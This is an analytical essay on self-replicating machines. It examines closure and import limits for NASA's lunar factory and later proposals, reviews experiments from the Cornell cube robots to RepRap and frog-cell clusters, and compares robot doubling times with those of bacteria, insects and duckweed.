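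The team also checked whether the soil would supply enough of each element, assuming 40 tons of soil per ton of factory, slightly less than the 45 in the table. Most elements were plentiful, but hydrogen was barely sufficient. The 4,000 tons of soil processed in a year would yield about 200 kilograms of it. Water would take 39% of this, ammonia 27%, sulphuric acid 10% and other chemicals 19%, leaving 5% for leaks and nothing in reserve. If this proved too little, the team suggested digging more soil, finding soil richer in hydrogen, redesigning the chemistry, importing a little hydrogen or letting replication take longer than a year.

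To prove materials closure rigorously, the team would have needed the exact mass of every element in every robot and structure, and a calculation for every chemical process showing that the supply was sufficient. It did this only roughly, for the quantities it considered most critical.

### Making every part

The argument for parts closure is weaker. To prove closure, the team would have had to list every part in the seed, with its size and the number required, and then show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. The entire summer study, including three other teams, took about 10,000 hours, according to Freitas and Merkle.

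The team therefore used a list of types of part found in ordinary machines, such as bolts, shafts, pulleys, springs, gaskets and pipes. It argued that four processes could make nearly all of them:

- Casting metal in plaster moulds would produce most of the shaped parts, accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre when small.
- Depositing metal vapour on a surface would produce thin sheets for mirrors, solar cells and wire.
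- Drawing out melted rock would produce fibres for insulation.
- Cutting with lasers would finish the tenth or so of parts that needed more precision.

There are few enough processes that the fabrication machines might well be able to copy themselves. But making a general type of part is much easier than making one that meets the needs of a particular machine. Anyone who can cast metal can make some kind of shaft, but a shaft for a fast motor has to be straight, balanced and hard enough to last. The team's list of parts also includes gaskets, seals and hoses, but its list of required materials has no rubber or plastic. The team left chip-making equipment out of its argument and relied on a separate study for it.

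Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more generally, in Freitas and Gilbreath's summary, that a finite set of machines can make every part of every existing machine. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and making these takes a finite number of operations. It takes fewer machines than operations, because one machine can often do several jobs. This is true, but the set could be as large as the whole of modern industry, so the argument does not support closure at 100 tons.

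A paper design can reveal gaps more easily than it can prove there are none. The hydrogen calculation revealed a shortage that could have stopped the factory, and it required only estimates of what was in the soil and what the chemistry would use. Missing parts and unreliable machines are harder to identify on paper, and although a design can allow for breakdowns, only experience with the machines will show how often they happen. In this factory, a fault in the casting robot would delay every later stage. The NASA study can therefore support the claim that no known shortage of elements or energy rules out a one-year replication time, but it can't show that a working factory would replicate that fast.

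### What a small share of imports adds up to

A 100-ton factory that can make 96% of its own mass needs only 4 tons of imported parts to build a copy of itself. But the imports needed double each time the factory does. After ten doublings, the factory's mass reaches 102,400 tons. Imports make up 4% of the 102,300 tons added, or about 4,090 tons, which is roughly 40 times the mass of the original factory. The last doubling alone requires 2,048 tons, about half of those imports.

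| Closure by mass | Imports for the first copy | Imports over ten doublings | Imports for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 5,120 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 2,048 tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 512 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 102 tons | 51 tons |

At 96% closure, each ton of imports allows 25 tons of growth. This greatly reduces launch costs, but because the ratio is fixed, the factory can grow exponentially only while its imports also grow exponentially.

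Suppose rockets can deliver only 40 tons of parts a year, enough for 1,000 tons of new factory. A factory that starts at 100 tons and doubles every year reaches 1,600 tons after four years. Doubling again in the fifth year would require 64 tons of imports, more than the rockets can carry. From then on the factory adds 1,000 tons a year, however productive its machines are. Its next three doublings take 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 years.

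Wear increases the amount a factory must import. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and the replacements need the same share of imported parts, a 102,400-ton factory must import about 410 tons a year just to stay the same size.

Measuring closure by mass can also understate the gap. Computer chips weigh very little, but making them takes large and complicated equipment. A factory could be 96% closed by mass and still lack much of the machinery needed to make the last 4%. Transporting imported parts would be a much smaller problem on Earth than on the Moon, but their suppliers would still have to double output as often as the factory doubled.

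### Raising closure in stages

The NASA team, like von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, proposed to reach closure in steps, through a development programme on Earth. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it could reproduce. The robot would then learn to make other products. Next it would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make all the parts, including those of its new fabrication machines. Finally it would get only ores and soil. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro expected the whole programme to take 20 years.

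Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose raising closure on the Moon while the factory grows. The first machines would be advanced equipment from Earth, light enough to launch but unable to copy themselves. They would use poor materials to build a second generation that is cruder but has greater total output. Each later generation would be more sophisticated and need less from Earth.

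| Generation | What it makes on the Moon | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | complete machines |
| 2 | the same, then plastics, rubber and crude components | boxes of electronics |
| 3 | circuit boards, casings and simple components | chips |
| 4 | large equipment, including machines for making chips | no source specified for chips |
| 5 | chips and robots | little or none |
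| 6 | everything it needs | none |

Metzger and colleagues plan to import chips while the lunar industry is small and make them locally once it is large. They point out that full closure is far harder than nearly full closure, because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of a young factory's capacity. But they calculate that if the industry keeps growing exponentially, chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

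Suppose, for illustration, that a 100-ton factory starts at 96% closure and halves its import share with every doubling. The first doubling adds 100 tons and needs 4% of that in imports, or 4 tons. The second adds 200 tons and needs 2%, also 4 tons. Ten doublings would need 40 tons of imports, compared with about 4,090 tons if the share stayed at 4%. By the tenth doubling, however, the import share would have to be below 0.01%, so the factory could import chips and bearings only in tiny quantities.

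Metzger and colleagues' seed would also be much lighter than NASA's. Their first excavators weigh 0.35 tons, based on robots that they and others had built and tested, compared with 4.4 tons for NASA's mining robots. The ice discovered near the Moon's poles removes the shortage of hydrogen and also provides carbon and nitrogen. Metzger and colleagues also drop the requirement that every site contain a full set of machines. One plant could make chips for the whole Moon, much as specialised factories supply one another on Earth.

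In their model, 12 tons landed over about 20 years could grow into 156 tons of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. That is 13 times the landed mass, or fewer than four doublings. The NASA design allows for nine doublings in the same time, even though it is idle at night. With faster manufacturing and 41 tons landed, the model's result could be as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots, nearly 1,000 times the landed mass. The difference between the two outcomes depends largely on the assumed speed of the machines, which is an input to the model, like NASA's replication time.

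Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough and leave out the cost of developing the technology and of controlling the robots from Earth until they can work alone. Their timetable also assumes that robots will improve quickly enough. They expect that within a couple of decades robots will be able to build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

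## Machines that have copied themselves, in whole or in part

NASA's team proposed a development programme that would begin with a robot that assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and end with a factory that needs only ores and soil. Engineers have built several such robots, one of which assembled its copy in 135 seconds, but nobody has built the factory. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) wrote in *RepRap*, a paper on a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts, that no machine had yet copied itself unaided from raw materials. A demonstration from October 2026 still starts with finished modules.

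| Machine | Parts supplied | Work done by the machine | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot, 2003 | four finished sections, already programmed | found the sections and joined them | 135 seconds |
| Cornell cube robot, 2005 | complete cubes with motors and software | stacked cubes into a second robot | 2.5 minutes |
| RepRap printer, 2008 onwards | motors, electronics, metal parts, plastic filament | printed its plastic parts | about 60 hours of printing, plus assembly by people |
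| Clusters of frog cells, 2021 | about 60,000 loose living cells | pushed cells into piles that became new clusters | one week |
| Columbia bar robot, 2024 | complete bars with motors and batteries | lifted other bars so that they could join up, with people at the controls | about 10 minutes, for a partial copy |
| Columbia folding robots, 2026 | complete modules with motors and batteries | collected the modules, folded them and released the copy, with a person steering | not reported |

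The fastest machines on the list received the most complicated parts. The printer made some of its parts from a simpler material, but printing them took days, and people did the assembly.

### Robots that assemble finished modules

The Lego robot followed lines on the ground to find the four sections of its copy, according to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a survey of research on groups of robots. Magnets and specially shaped blocks held the sections together. The copy's controller already contained the same program as the original's, so the original did not have to copy its instructions the way von Neumann's machine does.

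The robots in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) were built from identical cubes about 10 centimetres across. Each cube's two halves swivel against each other, and electromagnets on its faces grip or release neighbouring cubes. According to Cornell University's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a stack of four cubes bends over like an arm and sets its top cube on the table. It then fetches more cubes from fixed feeding points and adds them to the new stack. The original stack cannot reach over a robot as tall as itself, so the half-built copy bends to help. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* gives the copying time as two and a half minutes.

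The cubes drew their power from the table, and the experimenters restocked the feeding points. Each cube already contained all the machinery and the complete program for replication. The parent only had to arrange the cubes correctly, which is a small part of making a robot.

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots from bars that lengthen and shorten, with a magnet at each end. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, which can crawl, topple over obstacles and use a seventh bar as a walking stick. In one experiment, a seven-bar robot stood over a slot in a raised platform, reached down with its spare bar and lifted one corner of a flat arrangement of six others, which could then close up into a tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes and succeeded in three of ten attempts, after the researchers had adjusted the set-up over dozens of trials.

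The new robot was not a full copy because it lacked a seventh bar, although a tetrahedron picked one up in a separate experiment. People also controlled all the bars from a keyboard. To see what the bars would do without a skilled operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The bars joined into the flat six-bar shape in 44% of the runs, but never into a tetrahedron. Each real bar contains more than $200 of materials, so a seven-bar robot needs ready-made bars containing more than $1,400 of materials.

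The October 2026 demonstration produced full copies. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a three-module robot and a five-module robot from a single design of module. Each robot gathered as many loose modules as it contained. The new modules then folded into a second robot, which broke away and moved independently. The loose modules were scattered around the workspace instead of placed at feeding points, but a human operator found them, steered the parent robot with three commands (step forward, turn left and turn right) and judged by eye whether each module had attached.

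Zhang and colleagues report one success with each robot. They have not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy, which the NASA team would have required as proof that a robot could reproduce.

### Clusters of frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, made replicators out of living tissue. They took stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew hair-like projections and began to swim. The researchers put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and, over five days, could develop into new swimming balls. No new balls formed in dishes that contained only loose cells.

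The researchers moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, and the process sometimes began again. Each round took a week. But each generation had fewer and smaller offspring than the one before, until they were too small to swim. In four of five trials, replication stopped after one round, and in the fifth it stopped after two.

Kriegman and colleagues searched for a better parent shape with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best performers. The search produced a C shape, which gathers more cells. Parents sculpted into this shape averaged three rounds of replication, with a maximum of four. But their offspring were ordinary balls, so the improvement lasted only while later generations still benefited from the larger first generation. The experiment therefore has a replication time of a week but no steady doubling time.

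A simulation in the same paper illustrates another way that growth can fail to keep a constant doubling time. C-shaped clusters moved among loose wires and sometimes completed a circuit, which switched on a light. Their offspring then went into new dishes with new circuits. The number of lights switched on grew with the square of time. That eventually exceeds what any fixed number of non-replicating robots could achieve, but it is slower than exponential growth. If such a total doubles between week 10 and week 14, it will double again in week 20 and then in week 28.

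### A printer that makes some of its own parts

Unlike the module robots, RepRap makes parts as well as using them. It is a 3D printer that melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, proposed it in 2004 and gave the designs away so that anyone with a RepRap could print the parts of another. He left assembly to people, who are much better than machines at handling small parts. Jones and colleagues compare this to flowers and bees, since people help the printer reproduce and it makes them useful goods in return.

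The first copy was running by May 2008. The parent machine had printed all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself in about 20 minutes. The builders bought the motors, electronics, steel rods and drive belts, and used measuring tools to adjust the copy until it was as accurate as its parent.

Jones and colleagues calculate that the printer makes 48% of its own parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% including them. RepRap's *About* page gives 70% for a later model, again without nuts and bolts. These percentages are poor measures of closure because they count a plastic bracket and a motor as one part each. They can also rise without the printer making anything more difficult. When some users replaced the ball bearings with simpler plain ones, the share rose from 48% to 57%, but they still had to buy the motors and chips.

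The second version of RepRap contains 1,110 millilitres of printed plastic and prints about 19 millilitres of finished parts an hour, so one machine can print a set of these parts in about 58 hours. If printing were the only limit, the number of machines could double about every two and a half days.

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines derived from them, or one doubling every three months. This is about 37 times slower than the printing time would allow. Even this rate overstates how fast the machines copied themselves, because the total includes similar printers that companies and hobbyists made by other methods, such as laser cutting. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many were true copies. For each new RepRap, someone had to want a printer, buy the other parts and put it together,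 and a faster printer would not have shortened any of these steps.

### Printing the motors and electronics

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is trying to expand the range of parts a printer like RepRap can make so that it can copy itself on the Moon. To do that, the printer would also need to print its own metal parts, motors, electronics and power supply. He started with motors because almost every machine in the production chain needs them, including rovers, pumps and the printer itself.

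Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, assembled a working motor by hand from printed parts. They printed the rotor core from a commercial plastic filament containing iron particles and the permanent magnets from powder, and built up the coils from layers of copper. The motor performed poorly because a motor's strength depends on fitting many turns of wire into a small space, and their method could not pack the turns tightly enough. Fabbaloo's *MIT Engineers 3D Print Fully Functional Electric Motor* (February 2026) reported that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had printed a working motor on a machine that handles four materials in one job. Both projects still depend on outside suppliers for printable magnetic and conductive materials.

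Electronics are further behind. Ellery considers it virtually impossible to make modern chips on the Moon, so he proposes to print vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. Vacuum tubes are much bulkier than transistors, so the machine would have more to build in each copy. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Ellery acknowledged that his group had not yet printed any electronics and estimated that a working prototype similar to RepRap was six years away. Eight years later, his group was still assembling its printed motor by hand.

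The 2017 paper also forecasts that one machine on the Moon could become about a million within six years. The forecast assumes that a generation takes six months, which no experiment has measured, and that every machine makes two copies per generation, so the population triples each time. Tripling 12 times gives about 530,000 machines, whereas one copy per generation would give 4,096.

### From copying time to economic growth

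If the Cornell robots could double every two and a half minutes, one robot would become 16.8 million in an hour, and they would need about 67 million cubes. The two and a half minutes don't include the time to make those cubes. Once the supply of cubes ran short, faster assembly would make no difference, as with the lunar factory's imported parts.

Hod Lipson, who led the Cornell laboratory, describes self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* gives the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and terribly in deep space. The cube robot replicated well on a powered table where people brought it cubes. A robot economy would have to provide its own equivalent of the table and cubes, and its doubling time would depend mostly on how long that took.

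Doubling the number of robots may not double their output, even when parts are plentiful. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, built a robot from lattice blocks, bought-in motors and circuit boards, and simulated it assembling copies of itself. They also calculated how quickly such robots could build a large cube from small blocks collected at ground level. Doubling the length of the cube's sides requires eight times as many blocks, each carried about twice as far, so one robot would take about 16 times as long. Two robots would take about eight times as long, which means that together they would place blocks no faster than one robot did on the smaller cube. In the calculation, output kept rising with the size of the job only when the robots also built larger robots that could carry many blocks per trip.

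The nearest industrial equivalent to these experiments is a factory that uses its own robots to help build new ones, as the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has long done. Unlike the laboratory machines, the robots it makes can do useful work in other factories. But such a plant still needs steel, bearings and chips from suppliers, and people to install and maintain its equipment. The time it takes to finish a robot therefore measures the plant's output, not how long the factory and its suppliers would take to copy themselves.

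## Comparisons with cells, insects and plants

Living things are the only known replicators that build complete copies of themselves from simple materials, and biologists have measured how fast many of them multiply. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to support their forecast that robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Organisms prove that self-replication can happen this quickly. Whether industry could match them depends on why they multiply so quickly and how much they rely on their surroundings.

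### Measured doubling times

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 9–18 minutes | rich, salty broth |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 21–25 minutes | glucose and mineral salts |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 17–18 minutes | rich broth at 37°C |
| *E. coli* | 51–54 minutes | a simpler medium of known ingredients at 37°C |
| *E. coli* | about 15 hours | estimated average in the wild |
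| Fruit fly | about 1.1 days | calculated for ideal conditions at 29°C |
| Aphid | perhaps 1.4 days | calculated from a generation time of 4.7 days at 25°C |
| *Wolffia* duckweed | a day or two | floating on fresh water |
| Flour beetle | about 6 days | unlimited food and space |
| Rat | about 6 weeks | unlimited food and space |

The growth rates for *V. natriegens* come from *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), a review of the bacterium's use in biotechnology. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* adds that researchers have seen doubling times of under ten minutes mainly in rich broth, and only for short periods.

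Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times*, grew *E. coli* isolated from food in a rich broth and in a simpler medium. The cells took three times as long to double in the simpler medium, where they had to make most of the amino acids and vitamins that the broth supplies ready-made.

*The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates that wild *E. coli* divide about once every 15 hours. Nobody can watch the bacteria divide in the gut, so the paper calculates the length of a generation from mutations. It takes the number of mutations per generation, measured in the laboratory, and divides it by the number that wild bacteria accumulate per year. The estimate is rough, because stressed wild bacteria probably mutate more often per generation than well-fed laboratory ones.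 It also doesn't show how fast the population grows, since a gut population of constant size loses cells as fast as it makes them.

The Salk Institute (2021) describes *Wolffia*, a tiny floating duckweed, as the fastest-growing plant known. The figure of a day or two for its doubling time comes from a reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong. *Shortest Generation Time* (Li, 1995) reports a record generation time of 4.7 days for one aphid species. Aphids can reproduce without males, so every offspring can have young of its own. If each aphid left ten daughters per generation, the population would double about every 1.4 days. At 10°C the same species needs 21.3 days per generation.

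Davidson and Hadshar take their rat figure from an Indian school biology textbook, which gives growth rates of 0.015 a day for rats and 0.12 a day for flour beetles.

### From a life cycle to a growth rate

A bacterium splits in two, so its doubling time is simply the time between divisions. A fly lays eggs day after day, and each egg needs a week to become an adult that can lay more. Biologists combine these facts into a single growth rate, g, which they call the intrinsic rate of increase and usually write as r. It is the rate at which a population grows with unlimited food and space, once its mix of ages has settled. The Euler–Lotka equation determines it:

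∫ exp(−gx) l(x) m(x) dx = 1

Here x is age, l(x) is the fraction of newborn females still alive at that age, and m(x) is the number of daughters each living female produces per day. The factor exp(−gx) gives less weight to daughters born late in their mother's life. A population that doubles daily is about 1,000 times larger when a mother is ten days old than when she was born, so a daughter born then adds proportionally less to its growth.

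Davidson and Hadshar consider flies that take 7 days to develop from egg to adult and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half the eggs are female, each mother produces 50 daughters a day. With no deaths, the equation reduces to

g exp(7g) = 50

The solution is g ≈ 0.63 per day, which means the population doubles every 1.1 days. Eggs laid in the first week of adult life account for nearly 99% of the integral, so the fly's lifespan of about 40 days barely affects the result.

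Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at a doubling time of about one day, but they mistakenly say that one male and one female would become 202 adults in 8 days. Only the 100 eggs the female lays on her first day have time to mature by day 8, so there would be 102 adults, including the parents. Growth from 2 to 102 would mean a doubling every 1.4 days. The steady rate is faster because the population by then also includes about 700 eggs and larvae, which the adult count omits.

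| Change to the fly's life cycle | Growth rate (per day) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.1 days |
| 25 daughters a day instead of 50 | 0.55 | 1.3 days |
| Nine in ten die before adulthood | 0.37 | 1.9 days |
| 14 days to adulthood instead of 7 | 0.35 | 2.0 days |
| 3.5 days to adulthood instead of 7 | 1.09 | 0.6 days |

Halving the number of eggs adds only about four hours to the doubling time, while doubling the development time adds almost a day. Construction lag, the delay before new capital starts producing, has a similar effect on a fast-growing economy.

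The doubling time of 1.1 days is a best case, since it assumes that flies lay the maximum number of eggs every day and that none die. Even if nine-tenths of the young died, the population would still double in about two days. Flour beetle populations grow more slowly, at about a fifth of the fly's best-case rate.

### Brains, genes and useful products

Bacteria double much faster than flies, but Davidson and Hadshar leave them out. Fast growth is valuable to people only if the replicators can build all the other machines of a modern economy, and Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium could. They therefore look for the fastest replicators with brains, which let an animal respond to its senses with complicated behaviour. They accept that fruit flies may still be too weak and too simple, and offer rats as a more cautious example.

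A brain may be the wrong feature to look for, because genes and cell chemistry, rather than the brain, direct the construction of an animal's offspring, as they do in bacteria. Davidson and Hadshar themselves point out that nobody can program a fly. Its brain has no equivalent of the code that lets a computer chip run any software written in it.

Bacteria are easier to instruct. Biotechnologists add a gene, and the cell makes the corresponding protein along with everything it needs to copy itself. This resembles von Neumann's machine whose description includes an extra product, D. However, Brückner and colleagues note that making foreign proteins often slows bacterial growth, because it takes up the cell's resources or the protein is toxic. In one experiment they describe, extra oxygen produced more *V. natriegens* cells but not substantially more protein.

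Living things can also make only what cells can make. A fly makes only flies, and a bacterium makes molecules and more bacteria, but neither makes bearings, furnaces or power lines. Their doubling times therefore don't include the time an industrial replicator would spend making such things.

### Why small replicators are faster

*What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) separates two limits on a replicator's speed: how quickly it can build its molecules and how quickly it can get energy.

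A bacterium can take in dissolved food only as fast as the molecules drift to its surface. For a round cell, this supply increases in proportion to the cell's width, while the material needed for a copy increases with the cube of the width. A cell ten times wider receives food ten times as fast but needs a thousand times as much material, so it takes a hundred times as long to double if food is the limit.

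Larger organisms partly escape this limit by pumping food and oxygen through their bodies, but they still have less surface per kilogram. A cube with sides twice as long has four times the surface and eight times the volume. Davidson and Hadshar give this as a reason to expect small machines to reproduce faster, since they can absorb more material per kilogram.

Small machines also move shorter distances. If arms of all sizes move at the same speed in metres per second, an arm a tenth as long completes each movement in a tenth of the time. It handles smaller parts, but the machine it is copying is also smaller.

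Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, limit how fast cells can build. The proteins in an *E. coli* ribosome contain roughly 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome in a fast-growing cell joins about 20 a second, so it needs a little over six minutes to make another ribosome's proteins. Ribosomes also have to make all the cell's other proteins, so the nine-minute doubling of *V. natriegens* is probably close to the fastest that ribosomes allow. Fast growers carry more ribosomes, about 115,000 per cell in *V. natriegens* at its fastest and 70,000 in *E. coli*, according to Brückner and colleagues.

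The ribosome is in some ways the cell's machine tool, since it makes parts for everything, including other ribosomes. A cell cannot double faster than its ribosomes can copy themselves, and it takes longer than that because it has much else to copy.

### Scaling up from a fly to a robot

Across many species, the time needed to reproduce increases with roughly the fourth root of body mass. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species and nine real or proposed machines and drew the line

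t = 1.78 × 10⁷ M^(1/4)

where t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A leading explanation is that branching networks such as blood vessels deliver less energy to each kilogram of a larger body.

The same scaling gives a rough estimate of how fast a robot-sized animal might multiply. If a population of 1-milligram flies doubles every 2 days, a population of 100-kilogram animals would take about 200 days, because each animal is 10⁸ times as heavy as a fly and the fourth root of 10⁸ is 100. The rule also predicts 47 days for a 300-gram rat and 16 minutes for a bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Both predictions are close to the measured times, if the bacterium is *E. coli* in rich broth.

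The rule fails badly for other organisms. The leprosy bacterium takes 300 to 600 hours to double on mouse footpads, according to Gibson and colleagues, about a thousand times as long as *E. coli* at its best. To fit a fourth-root rule, it would have to be about a trillion times heavier than *E. coli*. A human population growing at 3% a year, which is fast for people, takes 23 years to double, but the rule gives six months for a 70-kilogram body.

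Size may even have the opposite effect among bacteria. On the podcast Complexity, the biophysicist Chris Kempes discusses a 2012 study he led on how microorganisms divide their energy between growth and maintenance. Larger bacteria use a greater share of their energy for growth than smaller ones, while in organisms with more complex cells that share falls with size.

Machines need not follow the same scaling rule as animals. Freitas and Merkle note that engines and electric motors scale with the cube root of mass instead. If we start from the fly again, a cube-root rule would give a 100-kilogram machine a doubling time of about two and a half years. Freitas and Merkle consider NASA's lunar factory close to their fourth-root line, although the line gives a doubling time of about ten years for 100 tons and the factory was designed to double in one. The NASA team chose the one-year figure in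 advance, so the factory is weak evidence for any scaling law.

### Machine tools at a fifth of normal size

The engineer Carl Feynman applies the argument about shorter movements to ordinary metalworking in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His proposed Autofac is a metal shed about a metre across, containing a two-armed robot and machine tools a fifth of their usual size. An AI system in a data centre runs it. People supply 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, which the machine turns into a 50-kilogram copy of itself.

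Feynman estimates from the prices of machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to build another full-sized machine shop, and a professional machinist agreed. Tools five times smaller finish in a fifth of the time if their parts move at the same speed. Working without rest makes the job four times faster again, but Feynman doubles the result because robots are clumsier than people:

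1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

At full size, the same calculation gives six months. Feynman stops at a factor of five, and some equipment does not shrink well even that far. Electric motors become larger relative to the machines around them, and ovens also scale badly. The Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* describes a related problem with building objects from melted drops. Small drops cool very fast, which gives more control over when the material melts but less control over where.

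Steelmaking is even harder to miniaturise, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for 100 Autofacs. The steel mill would therefore have to be a large plant shared by many Autofacs. At five batches a day, it could supply about 15,000 of them if each needed steel once a month.

Wear barely slows doubling if each machine makes several copies before it fails. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out. If it makes one every five weeks, the Euler–Lotka equation gives a doubling time less than a day longer than five weeks. With two copies, the doubling time would be about seven weeks, and with one, the machine would only replace itself. Dercuano's *self replication changes*, a set of engineering notes, also finds that the number of machines shrinks if they typically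 fail before they have copied themselves.

The larger weakness is incomplete closure, meaning that the Autofac can't make all its own parts. Feynman describes the whole economy as the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself, and the Autofac as a way of turning the economy's products into more machines. He imagines a billion Autofacs after three years, by which time they make their own steel and electricity. Each would still need about a kilogram of imported parts, including electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels, or a million tonnes in total. The five-week figure also covers only the work inside the shed, not the time needed to expand the industries that supply it.

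Small machines make small products, but Feynman's answer is that an Autofac can build a slightly larger Autofac, which can build a larger one still. Because copying takes longer at larger sizes, he would do most of the copying at small sizes and build the large machines at the end.

### Molecular machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect miniaturisation to end in nanotechnology, with machines small enough to build objects from molecules. Freitas and Merkle suggest that such machines could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, allowing a millionfold increase in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. But a millionfold increase is only about 20 doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

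Nobody has built such a machine, and the 1,000 seconds is a projection. Cells show that molecular machinery can replicate this fast, but only using the materials and reactions that life uses. Freitas and Merkle think artificial replicators could be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size, but with a higher power density. However, their theoretical design for a molecular assembler would have to copy itself at least 1,000 times faster to match living things of its size.

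A molecular factory would also have to make large objects. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposed layout in which a cube-shaped machine assembles parts from four cubes half as wide. Each of those receives smaller parts from four smaller cubes, and so on down to the molecular scale. Adding a stage that doubles the factory's width multiplies its mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own mass.

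J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, showed that the cube-root rule applies to any such factory whose stages are all scale models of one another. Under this rule, a factory 1,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to copy itself. Hall found that a branching design, whose stages change in length and width by different factors, could in principle follow the fourth-root rule, so the heavier factory would take only 5.6 times as long. He left open whether anyone could design real assembly machinery this way.

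### What the surroundings provide

*E. coli*'s two laboratory doubling times give a rough idea of how much closure slows growth. In broth, the cells import many of their parts, and they take three times as long to double when they have to make those parts themselves. Even the simpler media are far from raw materials. At the rates Brückner and colleagues report, *V. natriegens* growing on glucose consumes roughly two grams of sugar for each gram of new cells, and a plant had to make that sugar before a factory purified it.

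Insects have the same advantage. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, and flour beetles live on grain that people have grown, harvested and milled. A self-sufficient robot economy would have to do the equivalent work itself, starting with ore and sunlight.

Duckweed is a better comparison because it gathers its own energy. It makes its tissue from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and still doubles in a day or two. The reader who gave that figure argues that no physical law requires solar panels to take a year to repay their cost. This is a fair conclusion about what physics allows, though leaves differ from solar panels and duckweed does not make steel. The duckweed *Wolffia* also has no roots, and the Salk Institute hopes it will help explain how plants balance growth against rooting and defence from pests. A replicator can multiply faster if it leaves out functions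 that a longer-lived or more versatile one would need.

Duckweed soon runs out of room, like the imagined ocean algae. A square metre of duckweed that doubled every two days would cover a one-hectare pond in about 27 days, and the light falling on the pond would then limit growth.

Slow delivery can limit growth before the total supply runs out. Growers have raised *V. natriegens* to 60 grams of dry cells per litre by feeding it glucose. At the rate of oxygen use Brückner and colleagues give, cells this dense would need about 54 grams of oxygen per litre every hour to work at full speed. Water in contact with air holds less than a hundredth of a gram per litre, which would last under a second. Growers have to add more oxygen by stirring and bubbling, and in large tanks the rate at which they can add it often limits growth. Cells that double within half an hour in a flask may therefore grow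 more slowly in an industrial tank.

### Robots made from fly-sized units

One proposal is to combine the growth rate of insects with the usefulness of large robots. AI systems would design the DNA of a fly-sized organism, and laboratories would make the first 1,000, each weighing a milligram. The organisms would breed on cheap feed, then combine into 100-kilogram robots through something like metamorphosis. Those robots would build mines, power plants and factories.

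Ten billion such robots would weigh 10¹² kilograms, which is 10¹⁵ times the one-gram mass of the original organisms. Growing that much would take about 50 doublings, or 100 days at one doubling every two days. The proposal keeps the doubling time short by doing all the growing at the scale of a fly, much as Feynman would do most of his copying with small machines. By the fourth-root rule, 100-kilogram animals would need about 200 days to double once.

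Davidson has replied that metamorphosis changes the body of a single animal, and asks whether there is any example of it joining millions of animals into one. He sees a clear pattern in biology that larger and more sophisticated organisms reproduce more slowly, and says clever design may not be able to avoid it. He also doubts that DNA could make the flies as flexible as human workers, or that the flies could learn to take instructions from an AI system. Kriegman and colleagues did make moving bodies from loose frog cells, but those bodies contained a few thousand cells at most and could do little except swim.

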